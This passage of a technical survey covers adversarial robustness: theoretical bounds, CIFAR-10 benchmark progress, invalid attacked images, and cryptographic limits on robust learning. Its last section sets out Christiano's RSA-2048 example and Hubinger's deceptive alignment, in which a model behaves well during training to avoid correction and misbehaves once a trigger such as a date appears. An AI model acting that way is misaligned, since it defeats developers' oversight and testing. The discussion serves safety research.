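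*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) bases a more optimistic argument on the fact that real images make up a small share of possible ones. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calls data localized if nearly all of it lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Localized data violates the assumptions of the theorems showing that adversarial examples are inevitable, but a robust classifier may still not exist, because the regions for two classes could touch. If the classes are also well separated, a robust classifier is guaranteed to exist. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so theory alone cannot establish whether they meet these conditions.

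### The law of robustness

A robust classifier may also need to be very large. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a lower bound on the number of parameters a model needs to fit noisy data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the model's output to the change in input that caused it. If this constant is low, a small change to the input can't change the output much.

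Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, so that it has memorized some of the noise. Its Lipschitz constant must then be at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Fitting the labels takes only about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

The proof uses concentration of measure again. On concentrated data, a smooth function has almost the same value nearly everywhere, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. For a function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the chance of matching all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ functions that differ meaningfully. So $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for any of them to have a reasonable chance of matching the labels.

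Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on 60,000 handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, but digits vary in far fewer independent ways, perhaps 15 to 150. Using that range for $d$, the law gives one to ten million parameters. The networks in the experiments became robust at between 200,000 and three million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke called this comparison highly speculative.

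The law sets a minimum size for a smooth model, but a model of that size need not be smooth. The law does not apply if training stops before the model starts to fit the noise. The original proof assumes a limit on the size of the parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke showed that three-layer networks can violate the law without that limit. Shmalo (2026) proved in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that the law holds for two-layer networks, up to a logarithmic factor, however large their parameters are. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a similar requirement of about $nd$ parameters for classifiers.

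The requirement may be lower for data that is less tightly concentrated. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, studied distributions in which extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian. He proved the same bound for models whose complexity (roughly the number of parameters times a logarithm) is at most 61 times the number of examples. In high dimensions, a model with $nd$ parameters is well above that limit. For larger models he proved only a weaker bound, under which about $n\sqrt d$ parameters could be enough, and he showed that this bound cannot be much improved for some distributions.

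### From smooth models to robust error

The law relates a model's smoothness to its error on training examples. Adversarial training is supposed to reduce robust error on new inputs, and Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects them through overfitting. A smooth model that has memorized noisy labels can do well on attacked training examples, but it cannot predict the noise in new ones.

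Suppose the label noise has variance 0.04 and the model's average squared error on the training examples is 0.01. If an attack can change the model's output by at most 0.05, the robust training error is at most $(0.1+0.05)^2 = 0.0225$. On new examples, the model's average squared error is at least 0.04 even without an attack, so the robust training error greatly underestimates the model's error on new examples.

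More and colleagues used this gap to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant proportional to $n^{1/d}$. Wu, Huang and Zhang had already found the same growth rate for any distribution on a bounded region in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). This growth is extremely slow in high dimensions. For 60,000 images of digits with 784 pixels each, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.014, so a model could satisfy the bound and still be very smooth.

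More and colleagues also derived a bound for models with low robust error on new inputs. This bound depends on the attack size and, for a fixed attack size, stops growing as the number of examples increases. Neither of their bounds involves the number of parameters, so it is still unclear how large a model must be to have low robust error on new inputs.

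## Photographs: the right answer when an image has been altered

Researchers have had to find out by experiment how robust adversarial training can make a classifier of photographs. Their longest-running test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Every pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and the standard rules let the attacker change each value by up to 8. People usually notice little or no difference.

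### From 44% to 74%

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their robust accuracy on 10,000 test photographs under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Year | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | No adversarial training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues' unlabelled photographs added | 89.7% | 59.5% |
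| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images added | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images from a better generator added | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images added | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Much of the gain came from extra data, as the theory of Gaussian clouds suggests. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so developers use image generators to make more. The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. The 2023 model had the same design as the 2021 model and was trained on half as many synthetic images, but its robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher.

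In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied the share of synthetic images and kept the rest of the training the same. Their network reached 56.9% robust accuracy when trained only on the original photographs and 73.8% when nine in ten images were synthetic, both measured with a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Their largest network reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, slightly above the best result on the RobustBench leaderboard, which does not list their network.

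Progress on the leaderboard has since stalled. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on it for this attack size, none newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 73.71% model first. Another entry added a processing step to that model and seemed to raise its robust accuracy to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the new step reduced this to 73.10%, lower than without the step.

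### A fitted curve with a ceiling near 90%

The 73.71% model came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know how much further larger models and more data could take the method, so they trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a curve to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the loss is

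$$L = 0.48+\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The two fractions shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, but the 0.48 remains. In these experiments, accuracy under attack was close to $1.26-0.75L$, so a loss of 0.48 corresponds to about 90%.

For a network with 300 million parameters trained on 300 million images, the fractions are about 0.06 and 0.11, the loss is 0.65, and the predicted accuracy is 77%. Each row of the table has ten times as many parameters and images as the row before it, which takes a hundred times as much computing.

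| Parameters, and also images | Arithmetic operations in training | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | $7\times10^{20}$ | 77% |
| 3 billion | $7\times10^{22}$ | 82% |
| 30 billion | $7\times10^{24}$ | 85% |
| 300 billion | $7\times10^{26}$ | 87% |
| No limit | – | 90% |

Each hundredfold increase in computing closes only about 40% of the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Adversarial training requires a lot of computing partly because the adversary takes ten search steps for every image, so each training step needs about nine times as much computing as an ordinary one.

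The method can become more efficient. Using the curve, the researchers trained a network that was about one point more robust than the previous record holder and less than a third its size, with the same amount of computing. But greater efficiency only speeds up the approach to the ceiling. Imperfect synthetic images also lower the ceiling, to about 84% at the quality of the generators they used.

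The 90% figure is an extrapolation, since $10^{30}$ operations is billions of times more than any of the fitted runs used. Another formula fitted the data about as well but had a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the ceiling at about 87%. All the networks were also of one type, and Wu and colleagues' result with another type suggests that the curve depends on the network's design.

### More data without adversarial training

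Ordinary image models now train on far larger collections than CIFAR-10. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the extra data alone makes them robust. It compares 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Most of the models had no adversarial training. The attacks included colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, blurring and other damage, and redrawing in an artistic style. None used any knowledge of the model.

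On average, a model with ten times as much training data had an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower. But models with more data also tend to be larger. When the researchers separated the two effects, ten times as much data reduced the success rate by 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters reduced it by 12.5. At that rate, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion without enlarging the model would lower the success rate by about two points. The most robust model was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many were slightly less robust.

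This does not contradict Bartoldson and colleagues' curve, in which a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of parameters at the size of today's best CIFAR-10 models. They trained their networks on an attacked version of every image. Most of the 36 models had no such training, so extra images did little to make them robust. The attacks in the 2025 study were also much weaker than AutoAttack, and a model that resists them could still fail completely against an adaptive attack.

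### Attacked images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that their ceiling came from the labels. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four gave its original class, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid.

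In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. In one case, the attack had made a horse look like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object. If people could correctly classify all 7,371 images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

That match may be a coincidence. The attacks were aimed at the network, and an attack aimed at people might fool them more often. The three people also knew the project, and they made some mistakes even on the unaltered photographs, which are small and blurry.

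Invalid images account for only 28% of the model's failures. Without them, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. The attack still fools the best model on the leaderboard on roughly one valid photograph in five, and better labels would not fix these failures, because people can still recognize the original class in the pictures.

The problem can also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker attack they used in training made the same horse look like something between a horse and a dog. The image kept the label "horse", so training may have taught the model to ignore a real change.

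### When a robust model ignores too much

Larger attack sizes make this worse. A handwritten 1 might be a vertical line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Sliding it one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, because 20 go blank and 20 fill in, but it is still a 1. Adding a six-pixel bar at the top turns it into a 7. If a model's answer stays the same under every change of up to 40 pixels, it will label the 7 as a 1. With a limit of five pixels, the model can recognize the 7, but its training no longer covers the slide, and any limit large enough to cover the slide also covers the bar.

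Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the mistake on the 7 excessive invariance. They turned a real handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and models that were too robust still answered 3. The same thing can happen with photographs, where replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can change the image as much, by a standard measure, as adding noise that nobody can see.

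A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always put two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could classify every image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class.

They also tested robust models on handwritten digits. One researcher edited 50 digits by hand, trying to turn each into a different digit while changing each pixel by no more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new label. The researchers then gave the edited digits to a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. The guarantee held, but the model's label matched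 the human label on only 12% of the edited digits.

Mądry and colleagues' limit of 0.3 per pixel is also large enough to change how people read some digits. An automated method changed people's answers on 21 of 100 digits within that limit. On those digits, a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method never gave people's new answer, while an undefended network gave it a third of the time.

Reducing the limit helps only partly. Even networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 did worse on such digits than the undefended network. Adversarial training gives little protection against attacks larger than those used in training, but it does make networks ignore real differences that involve larger changes.

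Networks can learn this habit without losing accuracy on ordinary test digits because every digit is centred and upright, which lets crude clues work well. For example, an 8 tends to have many bright pixels, and small changes can't alter that count much. Tramèr and colleagues made such clues less reliable by also rotating and shifting the digits during training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

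### Several kinds of attack at once

An attacker can do more than change every pixel slightly. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that resistance to one kind of change can rule out resistance to another. They used a classification problem from Tsipras and colleagues in which the label is 1 or −1, one reliable feature usually matches the label, and 10,000 other features are each weakly correlated with it.

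The original attack shifts every weak feature slightly, and a classifier can resist it by using only the reliable feature. Tramèr and Boneh added a concentrated attack, which can change the features by a total of at most 2. This is enough to flip the reliable feature between 1 and −1, but a classifier can resist the attack by averaging the weak features.

No classifier can resist both attacks. After the spread-out attack, examples of class 1 usually have a reliable feature of 1 and weak features that point to −1. Examples of class −1 look exactly the same after the concentrated attack. A classifier that answers "1" for 80% of these examples is right on 80% of the first class and 20% of the other. The same is true with the classes swapped, so its average accuracy against the two attacks can't exceed 50%, which is no better than giving the same answer every time.

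Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data is far more complex than this. They looked for the same conflict on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes half the standard size. A network trained only on those changes had 71.0% robust accuracy against them. The table gives the results when the attacker could choose, for each photograph, between those changes and another type.

| Attacker's other option | Trained on small pixel changes only | Trained on both types |
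|---|---|---|
| Large changes to a few pixels | 16.4% | 61.1% |
| Rotating and shifting the photograph | 8.7% | 65.7% |

Training on both types recovered most of the loss. These networks made no mistakes on their training photographs, so their errors on new ones may come from too little data rather than an unavoidable conflict like the one in the theorem. But each added type makes training slower, and the attacker can also combine types. When the attacker applied a weaker rotation and weaker pixel changes to the same photograph, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

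On handwritten digits, training on three types at once made the network look more robust than it was. The network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so tiny changes to those pixels had no effect on the loss. The search condition failed because the training adversary relied on gradients and missed successful attacks that existed. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced accuracy to 52%.

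Robustness can carry over to unforeseen attacks that closely resemble the ones in training. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on photographs covered with coloured geometric patterns. The networks were robust to new shapes, sizes and rotations of the patterns, but not to new colours. A person would hardly see a new colour as a new kind of attack. Similarly, Go players see little difference between the rings that KataGo had to learn almost one by one.

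### Small changes that affect people

Image classifiers are supposed to agree with people, but people's answers may also depend on tiny changes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. In one experiment, neither version showed a cat. The researchers had altered one to make neural networks more likely to answer "cat", and added a mirror image of the same alteration to the other. People could look for as long as they liked. They chose the version altered towards "cat" a few percentage points more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255.

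This is a slight bias in a forced choice, and doesn't mean that people mistook the picture for a cat. Attacks on a robust network can have much larger effects on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that small changes designed with adversarially trained networks could strongly alter the class people saw, while changes designed with ordinary networks could not. They regard their estimates as lower bounds, because the networks are imperfect models of human vision. The result fits Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images, which came from attacking an unusually robust network.

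Other researchers doubt that people and networks respond to adversarial images in similar ways. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that people's agreement with networks was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. Agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as which answers people could choose from. However, the results depend heavily on which images are tested, and Gaziv and colleagues' findings are compatible with people disagreeing with ordinary networks about the images that fool those networks.

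If small changes can alter what people see, there are two ways to interpret the 90% ceiling. It could be a real limit on robustness, because even people get some of these images wrong, or the altered images could have the wrong labels. Bartoldson and colleagues favour the second view and want attacks to produce only valid images. If a former horse now looks like a dog to everyone, a classifier that answers "dog" is arguably correct. If an image shows no clear object, it has no correct label, so no answer should count as an error. On this view, the ceiling comes from how the benchmark scores altered images, and a classifier that follows what people see could still exist.

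The right answer also depends on the classifier's purpose. A classifier that sorts pictures by what they appear to show should answer "dog", while one meant to identify the animal that was in front of the camera should answer "horse". The second classifier cannot do this if the alteration has removed all trace of the horse.

Changing the definition doesn't make training easier. To make only valid changes, an adversary must detect when a change alters the class, which Tramèr and colleagues argue requires a perfect classifier. A panel of people could decide instead, as in Brown and colleagues' contest. But the 73.71% model was trained on 500 million altered images, far too many for people to check. Developers would have to use another model as the judge, as they often do with chatbots.

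## Robust classifiers that exist but cannot be learned in reasonable time

Classifiers of photographs have become more robust with more data and larger networks, but slowly. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation even with enough data, or a good algorithm exists but nobody has discovered it yet. They gave evidence that the obstacle is computing time rather than data.

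### What unlimited computing time buys

Suppose a developer has a list of $2^{1000}$ candidate classifiers, one of which correctly labels every allowed version of every input. The developer tests them all on random labelled examples and discards any that mislabels an allowed version of an example. A candidate with a robust error above 1% has a probability below $0.99^{70{,}000}$, or about $3\times10^{-306}$, of surviving 70,000 examples. The list has about $10^{301}$ candidates, so the chance that any bad one survives is less than 1 in 30,000. Doubling the length of the list would add only about 70 to the examples needed.

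Bubeck and colleagues proved a more general version, in which even the best candidate may have some robust error. It also covers infinite families of data distributions if a finite list approximates them well enough, for example when an image generator of a fixed size could closely imitate the data. In such cases, if a robust classifier exists, a modest amount of data is enough to find it. But no computer could test $10^{301}$ candidates, and each test requires finding the worst allowed change to every example.

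### Which classes of classifiers are learnable

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of classifiers is, even an infinite class. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that answer "no" below some cut-off on a line and "yes" above it have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot answer "yes" for the lower of two points and "no" for the higher. Without an attacker, a class is learnable from random examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

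Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make, as long as the learner knows what those changes are. The learner must also be free to return a classifier from outside the class. Ordinary adversarial training only returns classifiers from inside the class, because it picks one setting of a network's parameters.

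The proof that some classes require this freedom starts with 300 points whose correct label is "yes", spaced too far apart for the attacker's changes to overlap. Each classifier answers "yes" everywhere except at 100 other points, each within the attacker's reach of a different one of the 300. Every classifier is therefore robust at 200 of the original points and fails at the other 100. No two classifiers share any of the points where they answer wrongly, which keeps the VC dimension at 1.

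The examples all come from 200 points where one classifier is robust. Suppose the learner has seen 100 of them. It can choose a classifier with no traps near those 100, but that classifier's 100 traps must then be near the 200 points the learner has not seen. Only half of these unseen points can occur as examples, and the learner cannot tell from the data which half. On average, 50 traps will be near points that do occur, so the robust error will be 25%. For any given number of examples, a larger version of the construction causes the same problem. Combining infinitely many versions produces a single class for which no amount of data is enough.

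Taking a majority vote of any three classifiers from the class solves this problem. At most one of them outputs "no" at any point, so the majority outputs "yes" everywhere.

Montasser and colleagues' learner combines classifiers by vote, but the number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Their method runs robust training on every subset of the examples and lets the resulting classifiers vote. Suppose each example is left out in turn and the method is applied to the rest. The number of left-out examples on which an attacker can fool the vote is at most 60 times the VC dimension, however many examples there are. With a VC dimension of 10, that is at most 600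 failures, or 1% of 60,000 examples.

This is consistent with the result on Gaussian clouds, where learning a robust classifier took far more examples than learning an accurate one. The new theorem compares the hardest distributions for each kind of learning, and the clouds are unusually easy for ordinary learning.

Voting over all subsets of 60,000 examples would take $2^{60{,}000}$ training runs. A random selection of subsets is enough, but the number needed depends on the class's dual VC dimension, which can be exponential in its VC dimension. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently found the same bound for classes that contain a perfectly robust classifier. He also proved that some classes require about as many runs as their dual VC dimension, however much data is available.

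*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) shows that a simpler learner can stay close to the original class under a slightly easier standard. The learner is compared with the best classifier in the class when that classifier faces an attacker who can make slightly larger changes.

### Adversarial training with a perfect attacker

These learners assume a way to find the most robust classifier for any set of examples. Practical adversarial training instead adjusts a network in small steps. In *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, Li and Telgarsky (2023) proved that for networks with one hidden layer, two classes and almost any data, this training gets as close as we like to the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve. In one version of the theorem, training on a million examples requires about 1,000 hidden units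 and a million steps, and the robust error approaches the optimum as these numbers grow.

This theorem comes close to proving that adversarial training works in principle, but it requires a perfect attacker at every step, and Li and Telgarsky know of no efficient way to build one. It also requires training to stop while the parameters are still close to their starting values. Stopping early helps in practice too, because during long adversarial training, robust error often rises on new inputs while it keeps falling on the training examples. The amount of data and training needed depends on how complicated the best robust classifier is, so the theorem gives no universal limit. It also guarantees only the best achievable error, which could still be high.

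### A robust feature that looks random

For some tasks, a robust classifier exists but learning it would take an astronomical amount of time. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) built such a task from standard cryptographic components in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. "Reasonable time" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

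Each input contains a random string of, say, 128 bits, followed by a check bit. A secret rule, set by a 128-bit key, gives the correct check bit for every string. Inputs in class A contain the correct check bit, and inputs in class B contain the opposite one. An error-correcting code then spreads the string and the check bit over about 2,000 bits, so that anyone can recover both even after an attacker flips any 250 of them. One extra bit at the front gives the class directly, with 0 for A and 1 for B.

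Ordinary training succeeds easily by reading the front bit. The attacker removes all the information in that bit by setting it to 0 on every input, which takes at most one change per input. The check bit survives because the code spreads it too widely for 250 changes to destroy it.

Someone who has the key can recover the string, compute the correct check bit and compare it with the one in the input. This procedure is a fast classifier that is right on every attacked input. A learner without the key has only labelled examples, each of which reveals the correct check bit for one string. The rule that computes the check bit is a pseudorandom function, so no fast algorithm without the key can tell its outputs from coin flips. New inputs almost always contain new strings, so the learner can only guess, and its robust accuracy is about 50%.

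Adversarial training fails here even though four of the five conditions hold. A robust classifier exists, the damaging attack is trivial to find, the labels are correct, and 140 examples are enough to identify the key. A wrong key matches each example about half the time, so the chance that any of the $2^{128}$ possible keys is wrong but matches all 140 is about 1 in 4,000. Only the computation condition fails. Trying every key at a billion per second would take about $10^{22}$ years.

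The search would eventually end, so a learner with unlimited computing could succeed. But each extra bit in the key doubles the learner's work, while the attacker still needs only one change.

Degwekar and colleagues gave a more natural example that doesn't need the bit at the front, which may look contrived. Class A consists of the codewords of a random error-correcting code, and class B consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. A learner can quickly work out the code from exact codewords and generate new examples of both classes. Once the attacker flips a small number of random bits, telling the classes apart becomes a well-known problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Someone who built the code with a hidden shortcut can still classify the altered codewords quickly.

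In another of their tasks, a robust classifier exists but no fast program can compute it, because they replaced the keyed rule with a function that no fast algorithm can compute more accurately than by guessing. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) had pointed out in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* that the original list of four explanations missed this case.

The same paper contains an earlier task that is hard to learn. One class consists of random strings, and the other of strings from a generator whose output only looks random. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of a certain large number can distinguish the two classes. Degwekar and colleagues observed that the fast robust classifier for this task withstands only a fixed number of changed bits, however long the input is. They used error-correcting codes to raise this to an eighth of the bits.

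### Learners that work from averages

These results depend on unproven assumptions about cryptography. The construction by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn does not, but it applies only to learners in the statistical query model. Such a learner can request only the average of some quantity over all the data, which it receives with a small error, and has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent fits this model because each update is an average over examples.

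The two classes in their task differ only along a few hidden directions in a high-dimensional space. Along each of these, the values of one class cluster in the gaps between the clusters of the other, but both classes have the same mean, variance and many higher moments as a bell curve. In every other direction, both classes follow the bell curve. Averages over the data are therefore almost useless to a learner that doesn't already know the hidden directions, and there are exponentially many directions to try. One extra feature differs slightly between the classes, which makes ordinary learning easy until an attacker removes the difference.

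Bubeck and colleagues proved that robust learning then takes an exponential number of queries, even if the answers are extremely precise. Their proof doesn't cover learners that compare individual examples, though they expected those to fail too. Some problems that are hard in this model can be solved quickly by other means, but the only known cases of such an extreme gap involve solving a particular kind of linear equation.

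### Why a failure to learn would be useful

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a result in the opposite direction, deriving cryptography from a hard learning task. Suppose a task has a fast robust classifier, but no fast learner can find one, and a single attack program defeats all fast learners. Running this attack on examples from both classes produces two sets that barely overlap, because the robust classifier can separate them, yet no fast learner can tell them apart. A known construction turns any such pair of sets into a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. One-way functions are enough to build secret-key encryption. If the task has certain further properties, it also gives a weak form of public-key encryption.

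They call this a win-win result because people would get either a robust classifier or a new source of cryptography. They would find it very surprising if classifying images led to encryption, so they suggest that any robust classifiers that exist for natural tasks can be learned efficiently, and that researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

The argument has a gap, because attackers usually design an attack for a particular model. If every learner were vulnerable to a different attack, the theorem would not produce any cryptography. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies when attacks on individual models imply a single attack that works on all of them. In the paper, the attacker may choose any inputs but must make them look natural, because the defender may flag suspicious ones.

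They treated the contest as a zero-sum game and applied the minimax theorem. They found that every classification task that is learnable without an attacker has either an attack that defeats every defender with roughly the square root of its computing resources, or a defence that withstands every attacker limited in the same way. The guarantees are weak, however. With one choice of settings, the attack makes these smaller defenders wrong on at least 10% of inputs. The defence may be wrong on 25% of inputs, or on more if the rate at which it flags inputs under attack differs from its normal rate by at least 0.005 percentage points.

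The proof uses the fact that if two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong. This does not hold for tasks with many good answers, such as writing text. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues built one such task where neither side wins if the advantage is slightly smaller. A defender that did extra computation after seeing the input could resist attacks that defeated every fixed model of limited size.

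### When hardness helps the defender

Attackers also have limited time. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) designed a task in which adversarial inputs exist but no fast attacker can find them. They started with an ordinary classifier that small changes can fool, and attached a digital signature to every input. Only the holder of a secret key can produce this short code, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The new classifier refuses to answer if the signature is invalid.

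An attacker who alters the content must now forge a signature. An attacker with unlimited time can do this by trying every signature, and the forged input still counts as a small change because signatures are short. A fast attacker cannot do it unless the signature scheme is insecure. Each input also contains its own public key, which the attacker might replace with one whose secret key it knows. Garg and colleagues prevented this by storing the public key in an error-correcting code, so that replacing it is too large a change.

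They also built a task in which the classifier must always answer. Fast attackers almost never fool it, while unlimited ones can reduce its accuracy to about that of a coin flip. Such a gap requires hard problems. If a task has this gap and its examples are easy to generate, it can also be used to generate logic puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no fast algorithm can solve.

In such cases, the training adversary only has to find the failures that a later attacker could find. But the signatures protect the classifier only against small changes to an input that somebody else has signed. An attacker who may submit any input can create a new key pair and sign a bad input with it, so this defence would not help a chatbot whose users write their own prompts. Computational hardness also cannot help in every task. Garg and colleagues cite a proof by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that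 even fast attackers can find adversarial examples if an input's features are independent and the attacker may change a small share of them.

### What this says about natural tasks

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn suggested that adversarial examples may be an unavoidable result of limits on computation. They said the most important open question is whether this idea holds for natural data, and noted that researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images is.

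The main evidence that a learning process can produce a fairly robust classifier is that people recognize objects well despite small changes, although attacks on robust networks can also change what people see. Robust learning has also been proved possible in some simple cases. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, give an algorithm that learns robust linear classifiers when the data comes from a family of distributions that includes the bell curve. For an error tolerance of $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, it needs roughly $d^{1/\epsilon^2}$ examples. This counts as fast for any fixed tolerance because it is polynomial in $d$, but at $\epsilon=0.1$ the exponent is around 100.

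Results on photographs also differ from what the cryptographic tasks would produce. In those tasks, robust accuracy stays near 50% until the learner finds the key, so more data and computing bring no gradual improvement. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 44% to 74% as developers added synthetic images and enlarged their networks. Ordinary adversarial training can therefore learn at least some of the robust features in photographs, though others may still be much harder to learn.

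The theory may also be too coarse to show whether a robust classifier can be learned in reasonable time in practice. Degwekar and colleagues warn that they use polynomial running time as a proxy for efficiency. By that standard, a robust classifier of photographs could be efficiently learnable and still require the $10^{30}$ operations that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for matching human performance on CIFAR-10.

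## A model that fails only on inputs its adversary cannot produce

In the cryptographic tasks, the damaging attack is trivial to find, but the robust classifier takes too long to learn. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described the opposite situation in *Worst-case guarantees* (2019). He imagined a model with a flaw that would be easy to remove, but no adversary can produce an input that triggers it.

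### The RSA-2048 argument

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public series of factoring challenges. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody has published. Christiano's model behaves badly only when its input contains these two primes.

Such a model is possible because checking a number's prime factors is far easier than finding them. To factor 8,051 by hand, someone has to try one prime after another until reaching 83, but checking that 83 and 97 are the factors takes only one multiplication. For RSA-2048, the multiplication takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second, but there are about $10^{305}$ primes of the right size to try.

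If the training adversary can read and fully understand all of the model's parameters, it can describe exactly when the model will misbehave. But adversarial training needs an actual input that triggers the misbehavior, and the adversary can't produce one without factoring the number. On every input it can produce, the model does as well as a model without the flaw, so training has nothing to correct.

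After release, the model may read web pages and mathematical papers for years. If someone publishes the factors in that time, perhaps after inventing a new algorithm or building a large quantum computer, every copy that reads them will misbehave. Like an adversary that can't move the cheese in a maze, this one can't create some of the situations that arise in deployment.

Ordinary testing doesn't help either. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, calculated how much a clean test record is worth when failures happen at random. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in $n$ tests, and every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ uses is then

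$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% over the next thousand uses and 99.9% over the next billion. These figures assume that later inputs resemble the tests, which is false if a trigger appears only after release.

Christiano called the example silly, but the serious version is deceptive alignment, in which a model has goals its developers did not intend and behaves well during training only to avoid correction. Such a model would look for any reliable sign that training was over. In Hubinger's simplest example, the model could behave well until its input showed that the year was 2030. An adversary can easily fake a date, but it is much harder to fake everything the model might check the date against.

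There is reason to think a flaw like this would leave traces. Training develops an ability only if it affects the network's behaviour during training. Christiano argues that a model that misbehaves competently must therefore use mechanisms that also run on ordinary training inputs, where researchers could study them.

### Factoring after the 2026 records

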